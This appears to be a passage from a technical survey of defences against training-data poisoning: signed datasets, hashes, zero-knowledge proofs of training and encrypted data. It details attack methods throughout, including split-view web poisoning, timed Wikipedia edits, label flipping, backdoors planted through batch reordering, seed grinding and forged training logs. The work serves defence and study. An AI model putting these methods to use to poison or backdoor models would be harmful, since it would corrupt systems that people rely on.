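Selection can do more harm than it sounds. Suppose the company now trains on a million messages and uses a simpler rule, which flags a word if most of the sample messages containing it are spam. The word "prize" appears in 10% of all mail. Half of those messages are spam, and the rest are legitimate mail such as school newsletters and charity raffles. With an honest sample, the filter has about a 50% chance of flagging "prize".

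Contributors have sent in 1,010,000 signed records, so the collector has to leave out 10,000. He should choose these at random, but after drawing a random sample to keep, he counts the "prize" messages in it. If most are legitimate, he exchanges some of the legitimate ones for "prize" spam from the records he left out. The sample contains about 100,000 "prize" messages, so the difference between the numbers of legitimate and spam messages has a standard deviation of about 316. Each exchange changes that difference by two, so about 370 exchanges are enough to put spam in the majority in 99% of cases, and the average needed is about 63. The records he left out include about 500 "prize" spam messages.

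The filter now blocks the school newsletter almost every time, even though every signature is valid, every label is true, and the root matches. The filter's overall accuracy is unchanged because half of the "prize" mail is spam, so the filter gets half of it wrong whether it blocks that mail or lets it through.

A contributor can do the same thing without the collector's help. Suppose that one of the 100 people supplying the 10,000 messages has a large mailbox and submits 100 genuine spam messages that all contain "prize". About 990 of the other 9,900 messages contain that word, and the difference between how many of those are spam and how many aren't has a standard deviation of about 31. Her 100 messages make it more than 99.9% likely that the filter flags the word. The company might notice the repeated word if it read her submissions, but checking signatures doesn't involve reading them.

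These examples are simple because the rule only counts. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody don't discuss signatures, so we can only infer whether a collector who selects records could run the general √m attack. Most of their model fits. Their attacker inserts only correctly labelled records, so a collector could pick his replacements from surplus signed ones. He can estimate his running score with unsigned records, since those never enter the dataset. Unlike their attacker, he also sees all the records before he chooses.

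The fit is poorer in other respects. Their attacker can draw as many fresh records as he wants, but the pile is finite and he can use each record only once. If the record that would move the score is rare, the pile may not contain it, and the theorem doesn't indicate how large a pile would be enough. The theorem also assumes a deterministic learner. If the company draws its random seed after the collector publishes the root, he can't tailor his choices to that seed. (This wouldn't have saved the school newsletter, because counting words involves no randomness.)

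To keep the collector from choosing which records to include, the company can require him to include every valid record that arrives before a deadline, or it can hold a public random draw after the deadline to decide which ones to leave out. Contributors can then ask for Merkle proofs that their records are in the tree. A contributor can still choose what to select from her own mailbox before she signs.

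### Datasets collected from the web

Most very large training sets have no registered contributors. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image collections such as LAION-400M, which its makers distribute as a list of web addresses and captions. Users must download the images themselves, possibly years after the makers compiled the list. Domain names can expire in the meantime, and anyone can then buy them and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

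At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they examined for no more than $60 a year. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the images, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (They served error messages instead.)

They also tested whether replacing so few images can affect a model, using their own copy of LAION-400M. An attacker who buys a domain can change the images but not the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already suited their purpose. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

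Signatures tied to domain names would not have prevented this attack, because anyone who buys a domain can get a valid security certificate for it. Carlini and colleagues did so for the domains they bought. A downloader that required an authenticated connection to the original address would have accepted their images, because the researchers now legitimately held the keys.

A hash prevents an attacker from replacing an image after it has been listed. The dataset's maker records the SHA-256 hash of each image when adding it to the list, and the downloader discards any image whose hash doesn't match. If the list is trustworthy and the downloader performs the check, the attacker needs a collision-type break of the hash function to get a substitute accepted.

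The check also discards images that have changed harmlessly, for example because a website resized or re-encoded them. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, so the check would have discarded 1.8 million available images, or 62%. Very few of the changes seem to have been malicious. Among domains hosting more than ten of the images, the researchers found only one that had changed hands and now served visibly different pictures, and it belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of the images. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so the security argument no longer holds.

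Hashes also don't help if the data is already poisoned when somebody computes them. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month, and many training sets use these instead of the live site. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. Wikipedia copied articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits to match could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. The researchers based these figures on past edit records and made no edits of their own. The figures ignore the limits on editing that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who tried this at scale.

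The defence here is to give moderators more time. The researchers estimate that holding each article's snapshot for a day and then applying any reversions from trusted moderators would raise the share of malicious edits caught from about 50% to 90%. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also help. Both measures depend on moderators recognising malicious edits, and they may miss one that looks reasonable.

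Hashes only help if people publish and check them. Six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download tool gained an option to verify them. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version came without hashes. Two older face datasets had published hashes for years, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

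Even a careful downloader has to trust whoever maintains the list. A compromised maintainer could add false captions or send one customer a different list from everyone else's. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing every address, caption and hash in a public log, as web browsers require for security certificates. A log would expose a maintainer who shows different lists to different people and make omissions easier to spot. Someone would still have to read the captions to find a false one that appears in everyone's copy.

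### Signing the labels

Companies that pay people to label data are in a better position, because they know who the labellers are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) proposes signing each pair of data and label as it leaves the labelling process. Changing either one later invalidates the signature, so an attacker has to tamper with the data before a labeller sees it, get hired as a labeller, or both. Raff and colleagues point out that these attacks can only affect new data, so the company can return to an earlier version that it knows to be good. That requires knowing when the poisoning began. They also recommend sending the same item to several labellers, which makes a single dishonest labeller less effective.

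Raff and colleagues consider poisoning an unrealistic threat for the average company, partly because they think the attacker would have to change a lot of data. The 1,000 images out of 400 million are strong evidence against that assumption for anyone who trains on web data. However, Raff and colleagues found no real-world poisoning attack by an outsider with limited knowledge of the system, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out a split-view attack.

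A more recent design shows what signed labels can do and how easy it is to overstate their value. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at Melbourne intersections, then relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars and retrained it. The retrained network misclassified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Only about 3% of the recordings are of trucks, so misclassifying every truck lowers overall accuracy by at most about 3 points. The experiment was small, with one type of network and three training runs, and the 48 relabelled recordings were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training data.

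In Dahme's proposed defence, every stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it. Each leaf of a Merkle tree is a hash of a recording's identifier, its label, and the hashes of its audio file and the features computed from that file. The training program does not start if the root doesn't match.

The signatures use ML-DSA-65, a standard that its designers expect to withstand quantum computers. Dahme worries that somebody could save today's signed records and later use a quantum computer to forge a false history for a dataset. ML-DSA's security depends on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. *MAGIQ* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, describes an alternative, hash-based signatures, whose security depends only on properties of hash functions. The Merkle tree already needs a hash function, so with these signatures the whole pipeline could depend on hash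 functions alone.

Dahme's claim that this design eliminates the trust assumptions behind his attacks is right for an intruder who edits the label file after someone has signed it. But his list of possible attackers also includes a compromised labelling firm and a malicious insider. If the firm labels 48 trucks as cars and then signs the file, all the signatures and hashes will still verify. As Dahme notes, measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle would catch this. That requires no cryptography, only some test recordings with labels that the firm didn't supply.

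### Official guidance

Governments have started to recommend these measures. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to sign the original version of their training data with quantum-resistant signatures. Whoever makes a later change should sign the new version. The agencies also recommend keeping an append-only, signed record of all changes, checking the database's certificate before each training run, and stopping if the check fails. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, which is voluntary.

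The guidance recommends the hash defence for lists of web addresses. It treats text and images that a crawler collects directly from the web as harder to protect, because there is no trusted original to hash and no curator to catch malicious edits. For this data, it suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, much like the spam filter rule that required three contributors. This rule has a similar weakness, because one person can own many websites. Organisations that can't vet such data should avoid using it until better safeguards exist.

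The agencies also want dataset makers to certify, as far as they can, that their data contain nothing malicious or inaccurate. A signature on such a certificate proves who issued it, but the certificate's accuracy depends on how well the issuer filtered the data. According to the guidance, filtering at web scale is still done on a best-effort basis.

### Learning with a small trusted sample

A person can easily check a hundred records by hand, but not millions. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) analyzes how much a small checked sample helps when most of the other data may be false. The paper assumes that a fraction α of the records, possibly far below one half, are honest draws from the distribution of interest, and that the rest can be anything.

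In this setting, no algorithm can always find the right answer from the untrusted data alone. If α = 1/2, an attacker can submit a shifted copy of the honest data, which leaves two equally plausible answers, as in the casino example, but an algorithm can return both. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return a list of at most m answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a stated error. Charikar and colleagues aim for an m that is polynomial in 1/α, and ideally no more than 1/α.

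Short lists are possible because the attacker's records can't change the answer much unless they differ so much from the honest ones that they stand out as a separate cluster. The algorithm fits the data by solving an optimisation problem whose optimal value is low when all the records are honest. If the value is high, the algorithm identifies the records responsible and removes them.

Estimating an average in many dimensions is the simplest case. If the honest data have variance at most σ² in every direction, the error is at most a constant times σ when more than half the data are honest. When the honest fraction α is smaller, one answer on the list has an error of about σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors. With 10% honest data, σ/√α is about 3.2σ.

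To choose from the list, Charikar and colleagues use a semi-verified model, which adds k verified records known to come from the honest distribution. k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose the spam filter company has ten candidate filters, one of which errs on 2% of mail while the others err on at least 20%. It tests all ten on 100 verified messages and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. The good filter will make about two mistakes and each bad one about 20 or more, so the company has a more than 99% chance of picking the right one. With 1,000 candidates, about 170 verified messages would be enough, whereas learning a blocklist of 280 words from scratch could take thousands of verified messages.

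Signing only the 100 checked messages is a better use of signatures than signing everything. If the people who checked the messages sign them as a set, an intruder who can rewrite the rest of the database still can't alter the set or replace any message in it without invalidating the signature. The signature only preserves the result of the checking, so its value depends on how good the checking was. The messages also have to be a random sample of honest mail. If an attacker can influence which 100 messages the checkers receive, he may be able to make a bad filter look good.

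The results of Charikar and colleagues cover only convex loss functions. The number of mistakes a blocklist makes isn't a convex loss, so the ten candidate filters would have to come from some other method. The lists have also been rather inaccurate. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), none of the known proofs for list-decodable learning could guarantee high accuracy, and a learner that picks from an inaccurate list will be inaccurate too. How best to combine a few trusted records with many untrusted ones was still an open question.

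A test on 100 verified messages also doesn't help much against the spammer who mislabels his own advertisement, unless that advertisement is one of the 100.

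## What does a proof of training rule out?

A signed and carefully checked dataset is no use if whoever runs the training ignores it, and a proof of training is meant to prevent that. Suppose the spam filter company has published the Merkle root of its 10,000 messages and hired a contractor to train its filter, and a spammer bribes the contractor. The contractor could add the spammer's advertisement, labelled "legitimate", train on it for a few extra steps at the end, and hand over a filter that looks like any other.

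### The statement

A proof of training is a SNARK for one particular statement. The public part consists of:

- a commitment com_D to the dataset;
- the training algorithm with all its settings, such as the model's architecture, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps T;
- the random seed s;
- a commitment com_w to the finished weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The witness is the dataset D and the weights w, and the statement is that com_D opens to D, com_w opens to w, and

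w = Train(D, settings, s).

For neural networks, Train is a loop. It sets the initial weights w₀ from the seed, and at each step t it takes a small batch B_t of records, computes the gradient of the model's error on that batch, and moves the weights a little way against it:

w_{t+1} = w_t − γ · ∇L(w_t; B_t),

where γ is the learning rate. If the proof passes the check, then except with negligible probability the contractor ran this loop, from start to finish, on the company's own dataset. He cannot have added the advertisement, left records out, trained for extra steps on a private file or edited the weights by hand afterwards.

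### One gradient step as arithmetic

Most proof systems handle only addition and multiplication of whole numbers, modulo a large prime. Weights are fractions, so the prover stores each one in fixed-point form, for example as a whole number of thousandths. Suppose a spam filter has a single weight w, for the word "prize". It gives a message the score w·x, where x is the word's occurrences per hundred words, and the score should be 1 for spam. With squared error, the gradient is (w·x − 1)·x. If w = 0.333, x = 1.5 and γ = 0.1, the prover stores them as 333, 1,500 and 100.

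1. For the score, 333 × 1,500 = 499,500, which is in millionths. To get back to thousandths, the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder, and the constraint is 499,500 = 1,000 × 499 + 500.
2. The error is 499 − 1,000 = −501.
3. For the gradient, −501 × 1,500 = −751,500 = 1,000 × (−752) + 500.
4. For the update, 100 × (−752) = −75,200 = 1,000 × (−76) + 800, so the new weight is 333 + 76 = 409.

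Exact arithmetic would give 0.408075 instead of 0.409, and real systems use a much finer scale. Every remainder must also be between 0 and 999. Without that constraint, a cheating prover could claim a quotient of 100 and a remainder of 399,500 in the first line and set the weight to whatever she liked.

In a neural network, most of the work consists of matrix products. Each layer needs one product on the way forward and two on the way back. Checking C = A·B entry by entry would take as long as computing it, so provers use the sumcheck protocol:

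1. The prover commits to the three matrices. Each matrix defines a polynomial in the bits of its row and column numbers. The polynomial gives the matrix entries when every bit is 0 or 1, but it also has values in between.
2. The checker picks a random row u and column v, usually "in between" ones. If C is correct, C(u, v) equals the sum of A(u, k)·B(k, v) over all k.
3. The prover removes the bits of k from this sum one at a time. In each round she sends a polynomial g of degree two in one bit. The checker verifies that g(0) + g(1) equals the current total, picks a random number r, and makes g(r) the new total.
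4. When no bits are left, a single product remains, and the checker verifies it against the commitments.

Checking the product of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 12 rounds, while computing it directly takes 69 billion multiplications. A false claim passes a round only if two different polynomials of degree two agree at a random point. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prime near 2^254, so the chance of this is at most 2^−253 per round.

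Some functions in a language model, such as the exponentials in its attention layers, are neither sums nor products. For these, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. If her values are s_i and she uses table entry t_j a total of m_j times, then

Σ 1/(β + s_i) = Σ m_j/(β + t_j)

must hold at a random β. A value missing from the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can cancel, so the equation almost certainly fails. The same check keeps remainders in range. The tables of Liao and colleagues have 65,536 entries. That is too few for the inputs to attention, so they split each input into five digits and look up each digit separately.

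### Combining the steps

If every training step has its own proof, someone checking a long run might have to check a million of them. Recursive composition reduces this to one, because checking the last proof in effect checks all the earlier ones. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can turn it into constraints like any other. Proof t + 1 then shows both that the prover knows a valid proof for the committed weights after t steps and that one correct step on batch B_t leads from those weights to the next committed ones.

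*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system for proving that a deep network was trained correctly. Kaizen proves each training step with sumchecks and then composes the proofs, and the trainer doesn't need to fix the number of steps in advance. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) presents proofs of training for a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time, and combines the proofs with Merkle trees.

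For large language models, researchers have so far proved only fine-tuning with LoRA, which reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. Liao and colleagues, whose system is now called VeriLoRA, proved single LoRA steps on one training example for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but did not combine successive steps into one proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also proves small LoRA-style updates and combines them into a proof for a whole run.

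| System | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Full training, 10 million parameters, batches of 16 | 15 min per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| Li and Fan | Full training, 12 million parameters | 70 s per step | 165 kB | 0.02 s |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step, 13 billion parameters (OPT-13B) | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |
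| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A run of small updates (rank 8, 2,048 tokens per step) | 17 s per step | 4.1 MB | 0.18 s |

For the two full-training systems, proof size and checking time don't depend on the number of training steps. Their proving times were measured on different networks, so the drop from 15 minutes to 70 seconds isn't a like-for-like speed-up.

The table leaves out a newer system with larger numbers because it doesn't prove that the training was carried out as claimed. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is titled a "proof of training" and reports 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, a total of separate timings for the main operations on made-up inputs. But the researchers consider it impractical to prove every backward pass at that scale. Instead, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the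 trainer proves how well the committed model predicts it. This test is useful because the trainer can't prepare for it, but the proof doesn't cover the training data. The auditor would catch the spammer's contractor only by happening to choose the advertisement as test text.

### How far this is from a large language model

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful reference for scale because its figures are public. It has 405 billion parameters, and training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations on 16,384 GPUs.

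The prover of Liao and colleagues needs 803 seconds for one step of OPT-13B, including the commitments. A LoRA step takes roughly four operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example. Even if their example had 2,048 tokens, the most that OPT accepts, the step would contain

4 × (13 × 10^9) × 2,048 ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 operations,

so their GPU proves at most 1.3 × 10^11 operations per second. At that rate, Llama's training run would take 2.9 × 10^14 GPU-seconds to prove, or about 9 million GPU-years. With all 16,384 GPUs working on it, that is about 550 years. The training itself takes about ten weeks if each GPU manages 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is realistic for that hardware. Newer GPUs would speed up the proving, but combining the steps would add to it.

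*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an even more pessimistic estimate, that proving multiplies the cost of training by about 500,000. A $100 million training run would then cost about $50 trillion.

They think the trainer could get around this by proving only a sample of the training steps. The trainer would publish Merkle roots of the weights and intermediate results during training, and devices on the network would independently record what the machines send to each other. An auditor would then pick steps at random for the trainer to prove. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about three years away. Nobody has built it, and they list thirteen open problems.

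Sampling also weakens the guarantee, especially against poisoning, because a poisoner may need to tamper with only a few steps. If the contractor tampers with 100 steps out of a million and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of picking a bad one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues appeal to the PCP theorem, which shows that a checker can verify a long proof by reading a few random places in it. But the proof must first be rewritten in a highly redundant form, so that a single error spreads to a large share of it, and an ordinary record of a training run has no such redundancy. Sampling may well be good enough to check how much computing power a developer used, since a big lie about that would affect many steps.

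### Fixing the order and the randomness

If the statement covers the dataset and the algorithm but lets the contractor choose the batches, he can do serious damage with clean data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on models that change only which genuine records the model sees at each training step.

Two steps are enough to see why order matters. Write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients on two batches at the starting weights w, and H₁ and H₂ for the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how those gradients change as the weights move. After batch 1 and then batch 2, the weights are approximately

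w − γ(g₁ + g₂) + γ² H₂g₁.

In the reverse order, the last term is γ² H₁g₂. The first-order part is the same either way, but the second-order correction depends on the order, and an attacker can make the corrections add up over thousands of steps.

An image classifier normally reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. This fell to about 78% when the attacker only changed the order of whole batches. When the attacker could also move images between batches, accuracy peaked at 31% or less during the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still collecting the images, and was then little better than guessing. A text classifier was harder to harm. Reordering whole batches made almost no difference, but moving records between batches usually did.

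Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors this way. The attacker works out the gradient that a poisoned batch would produce, then searches the genuine data for a batch with nearly the same gradient. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker could see the model and 68% when he couldn't, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. A contractor could do the same and attach a valid proof that he had trained on the company's clean dataset.

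The Merkle root fixes the order in which the records are stored, so the statement only has to add a rule that turns the seed into batches. But the contractor can still cheat if he chooses the seed. Suppose that under one seed in twenty, the trained filter happens to let the spammer's advertisement through. If the contractor trains privately with 100 different seeds, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the filters will let it through. He can then prove that run and delete the rest. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a prover who picks the seed can bias a model while training it correctly.

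One remedy is a verifiable random function. The trainer registers a public key and keeps the matching secret key. For any input, the secret key yields exactly one random-looking value, together with a proof that anyone can check against the public key. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses these values to select the batches. The paper considers a trainer who has promised to delete a record but secretly wants to keep its influence. He would use the same trick as in the backdoor attack, searching for genuine records with the right gradient. If he picks the batches himself from 1,024 records, leaving out the one he promised to delete, he can choose from about 3 × 10^23 different batches of ten. If the function selects them, he gets about 103 batches per pass through the data and can't choose which.

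The order of events also matters, because a contractor who can choose his key after seeing the data can try keys until he likes the batches, just as he could with seeds. So he should register the key first, the company should then publish the Merkle root, and someone should draw a public random number to feed into the function only after that. The initial weights and any other random choices should come from the same source, and the contractor should get only one run.

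Tan and colleagues instead remove the problem by proving that the finished model is close to the best possible model for the committed dataset, however the trainer found it. The seed then hardly matters, and the size of the statement to be proved no longer depends on the number of training steps. This works only for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, so it covers simple models such as logistic regression but not neural networks. If the dataset is poisoned, the best possible model for it is poisoned too.

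### Why not just run the training again?

Re-running some of the training takes much less computation than proving it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that the trainer keep a log of intermediate weights (checkpoints) and the batches used between them. A verifier picks a few stretches of training, repeats them and compares the results with the log. The scheme was intended to make forging such a log for a stolen model take as much computation as training the model honestly.

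A proof of training does not reliably rule out forgery. Researchers soon found ways to forge proofs with less computation than honest training takes, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented forgeries that work across different settings of the verifier and need a fraction of the computation of earlier ones. The verifier can't expect an exact match and has to accept any result within some tolerance, so a forger can look for a series of fake checkpoints that all stay within it. To rule this out, one would have to know how far honest training runs can drift apart and how hard it is to reach given weights by another route, and these are open problems in learning theory. Longer keys wouldn't help, since the forger doesn't attack any cryptography. A poisoner could use the same tolerance to nudge each step of a real run slightly in his favour.

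The tolerance is there because computers round. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes out as 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with the hardware and from run to run. Two honest runs on the same data therefore give slightly different weights, and the differences grow.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the numerical differences between GPUs. The trainer and auditor both calculate at higher precision than they need and round after each operation. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that their results might disagree, the trainer records which way it was rounded and the auditor rounds it the same way. The method produced identical weights on three types of GPU, for an image model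 with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

Because the weights must match exactly, an attacker has no tolerance to exploit. Both sides store their weights in Merkle trees, and if the final weights differ, a binary search finds the first step where they differ, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. A judge then needs to examine only that step. The scheme proves nothing unless someone honest has the data and is willing to repeat the entire training run.

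At larger scale, making GPU computations repeatable slows them down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. For one common way of splitting a large model across GPUs, the existing settings for repeatability reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%.

SNARKs avoid this problem because arithmetic modulo a prime is exact, but they have a related one. The proof uses fixed-point arithmetic, while a GPU normally uses floating-point, and the two give slightly different results, as in the 0.409 example above. If the contractor trains in floating point and then produces a fixed-point proof, the proof is about a slightly different filter from the one he delivers. To avoid this, either he delivers the fixed-point weights or the proof system has to reproduce the GPU's rounding exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to reproduce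 the rounding. Ray and El Jazmi (2025), in *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, chose fixed-point numbers because floating-point ones make the proof require much more computation.

### Can a proof show that the data are free of poison?

Sun and Zhang (2023), in the short workshop paper *PoT*, claim that a model's owner can prove the training dataset is "free from poisoning attacks". They offer two tools for checking the data.

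The first is a proof of non-membership, which shows that a particular record is not in the dataset. One common method is to sort the records by hash before building the Merkle tree. The owner can then prove that a record is absent by revealing two neighbouring leaves, one with a smaller hash than the record's and one with a larger hash. Because the leaves are adjacent, the record cannot be between them. Sun and Zhang tested their version on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and it gave the right answer for every image they queried. Checking that 1,000 images were absent took 53 milliseconds.

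This is mainly meant to let artists and writers check whether a company has trained on their work, and it is useful for that. Against poisoning, it excludes only the records that somebody has thought to ask about. The company could prove that the spammer's advertisement isn't in its dataset even if the dataset contained a copy with one extra space, because the copy would have a different hash. To exclude all poison, the company would need a list of every possible poisoned record. Some records couldn't sensibly go on such a list, like the contributor's 100 genuine "prize" messages, which did harm only because there were so many of them.

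The second tool is a proof that the dataset has passed statistical tests for low-quality or suspicious data. The cryptography guarantees that the owner ran the tests and reported the results honestly, but it doesn't guarantee that the tests detect poisoned records. That depends on the statistical tests themselves, and a poisoner who knows them can design records that pass. Sun and Zhang report no experiments with this tool or with any poisoned data.

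Other systems allow more general checks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the committed data, with a proof that the result is correct. If a new attack is discovered, the developer could let auditors check for it without showing anyone the data, as long as somebody can specify what to look for.

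Perhaps the best use of a proof of training against poisoned data is to show that the trainer used an algorithm that tolerates some poison. One example is the rule that removes a word from the blocklist only if three different contributors have used it in legitimate mail. A contractor might quietly go back to the simpler rule, because it blocks less legitimate mail and his customers complain less. A proof of training would prevent that. The company could then rely on the rule's protection against two hostile contributors, although the proof doesn't show that there are only two. The proof also takes more computation for robust learners that train many models and combine their outputs by vote, since the contractor has to prove the training of every model.

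With the original rule, the bribed contributor's message still does damage. The contractor even has to use the message, because it is in the committed dataset and he couldn't produce a valid proof of training if he skipped it.

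## Can encrypted training data be protected against poisoning?

Encrypting the training data both hinders and helps a poisoner. If the spam filter company's 100 contributors all encrypt their messages, a hostile contributor can't study the other 9,900 messages before he writes his own. But the company can't read his either, so nobody will notice a message labelled "legitimate" that contains all 280 candidate words.

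### Attackers who can't see the other records

Several of the attacks described so far depend on reading the sample. The nasty attacker who kept "invoice" on the blocklist had to find the 60 legitimate messages that contained it. The collector who changed the outcome for "prize" had to count messages first, and the attacker in the √m attack recalculates his running score after every record.

Other attackers don't need such information. The bribed contributor knew only the candidate words, and the spammer who mislabelled his own advertisement knew only the advertisement. The malicious attacker in the casino example submits casino messages with the wrong label regardless of what else is in the sample, so hiding the sample can't lower the error he forces, which is η/(1 − η).

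However, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that secrecy makes a very large difference for some learning tasks. They compare two security games. A data-oblivious attacker knows the learning algorithm and the exact distribution of the data, but must submit k poisoned records before the challenger draws the honest ones. A data-aware attacker sees the honest records first. Neither game limits the attacker's computing power.

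The task is feature selection, such as finding the few genes, among thousands, that affect how severe a disease is. The attacker might be a drug company that wants an irrelevant gene to appear on the list because it sells a medicine that acts on it. The learner uses the Lasso, a standard method that picks the weights θ that minimise

‖Y − Xθ‖² + 2λ‖θ‖₁,

where X holds the features of all n patients, Y holds the severity of their disease, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. (This λ is a penalty and has nothing to do with key lengths.) The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero weights are the ones selected. The attacker wins if his records change that selection. The entries of each poisoned record may add up to at most 1 in absolute value, because a single record of unlimited size could do unlimited damage.

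The Lasso leaves a feature out as long as its correlation with the unexplained part of Y stays below λ. In any sample, some irrelevant features come much closer to λ than others by chance. A poisoned record with a 1 for the chosen feature, zeros elsewhere and an outcome of 1 raises that feature's correlation by about 1. If the correlation is already λ − 10, slightly more than ten such records will get the feature selected.

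A data-aware attacker searches the sample for the feature closest to λ, while a data-oblivious attacker has to guess which one it is. If the data are Gaussian, every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be the closest. The attacker can't target them all at once because record size is limited.

The theorem states that for any budget k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, such as 1% and 99%, there is a Lasso problem in which every data-oblivious attacker wins with probability at most ε₁, while some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε₂. The proof widens the gap by adding features. Each feature has a small, fixed chance of being weak, so with enough features at least one is almost certainly weak, but guessing which one gets no easier.

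Deng and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 300 records and 500,000 features, and let the attacker see anywhere from none to all of the records. The attacker who saw nothing needed significantly more poisoned records on average. A rough calculation suggests about three times as many, because the weakest of 500,000 features needs about a third as many poisoned records as a typical one if λ = 2σ√(n ln d), where d is the number of features and σ is the noise in Y.

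In two real sets of gene measurements, one with 187 people and 19,993 features and the other with 171 people and 5,748 features, even an attacker who saw half the records couldn't identify the weakest feature. On MNIST, a less noisy set of handwritten digits, seeing a smaller share of the data was enough to help the attacker. A contributor who sees only her own 1% of a noisy dataset is therefore probably close to data-oblivious.

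Deng and colleagues also studied classifiers that divide points in a plane with a line through the origin. An attacker who sees the sample can place all his points next to the true dividing line with the wrong labels, and the learner then turns the line to fit them. If he adds poisoned points equal to a share ε of the sample, the error is at least about ε/2. An attacker who doesn't know where the line is puts points near it only by luck, and raises the error by at most about 2ε² on average. For ε = 1%, these bounds are 0.5% and 0.02%.

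However, the second attacker doesn't know the labelling rule, whereas a real spammer has a good idea of what counts as spam. The Lasso result is better evidence for keeping data secret, because the attacker in that result knows everything except the particular sample.

### Checks on data that nobody can read

The company can still check encrypted records, but only by computing on them. It could run the blocklist rule that requires three different contributors. It could also count the candidate words in each message and give no weight to messages with more than 50. Somebody has to think of each check in advance, and each one adds to the amount of encrypted computation. A person reading the unencrypted messages might notice something that nobody thought to check for.

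The company could instead have the key holder decrypt a random sample. If he decrypts 100 of the 10,000 messages, he has a 1% chance of finding the bribed contributor's poisoned one. Decrypting everything would restore the company's ability to inspect the data, but the encryption would no longer hide it from a hostile employee.

### Changing a record without reading it

Encryption also does little to stop somebody from altering the records on their way to the learner. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), a poisoner can flip a label that he can't read, and a simplified version of a common scheme shows how. The secret key is a vector s, and an encrypted bit m is a pair (a, b), where a is a random vector and

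b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e + 500m (mod 1,000).

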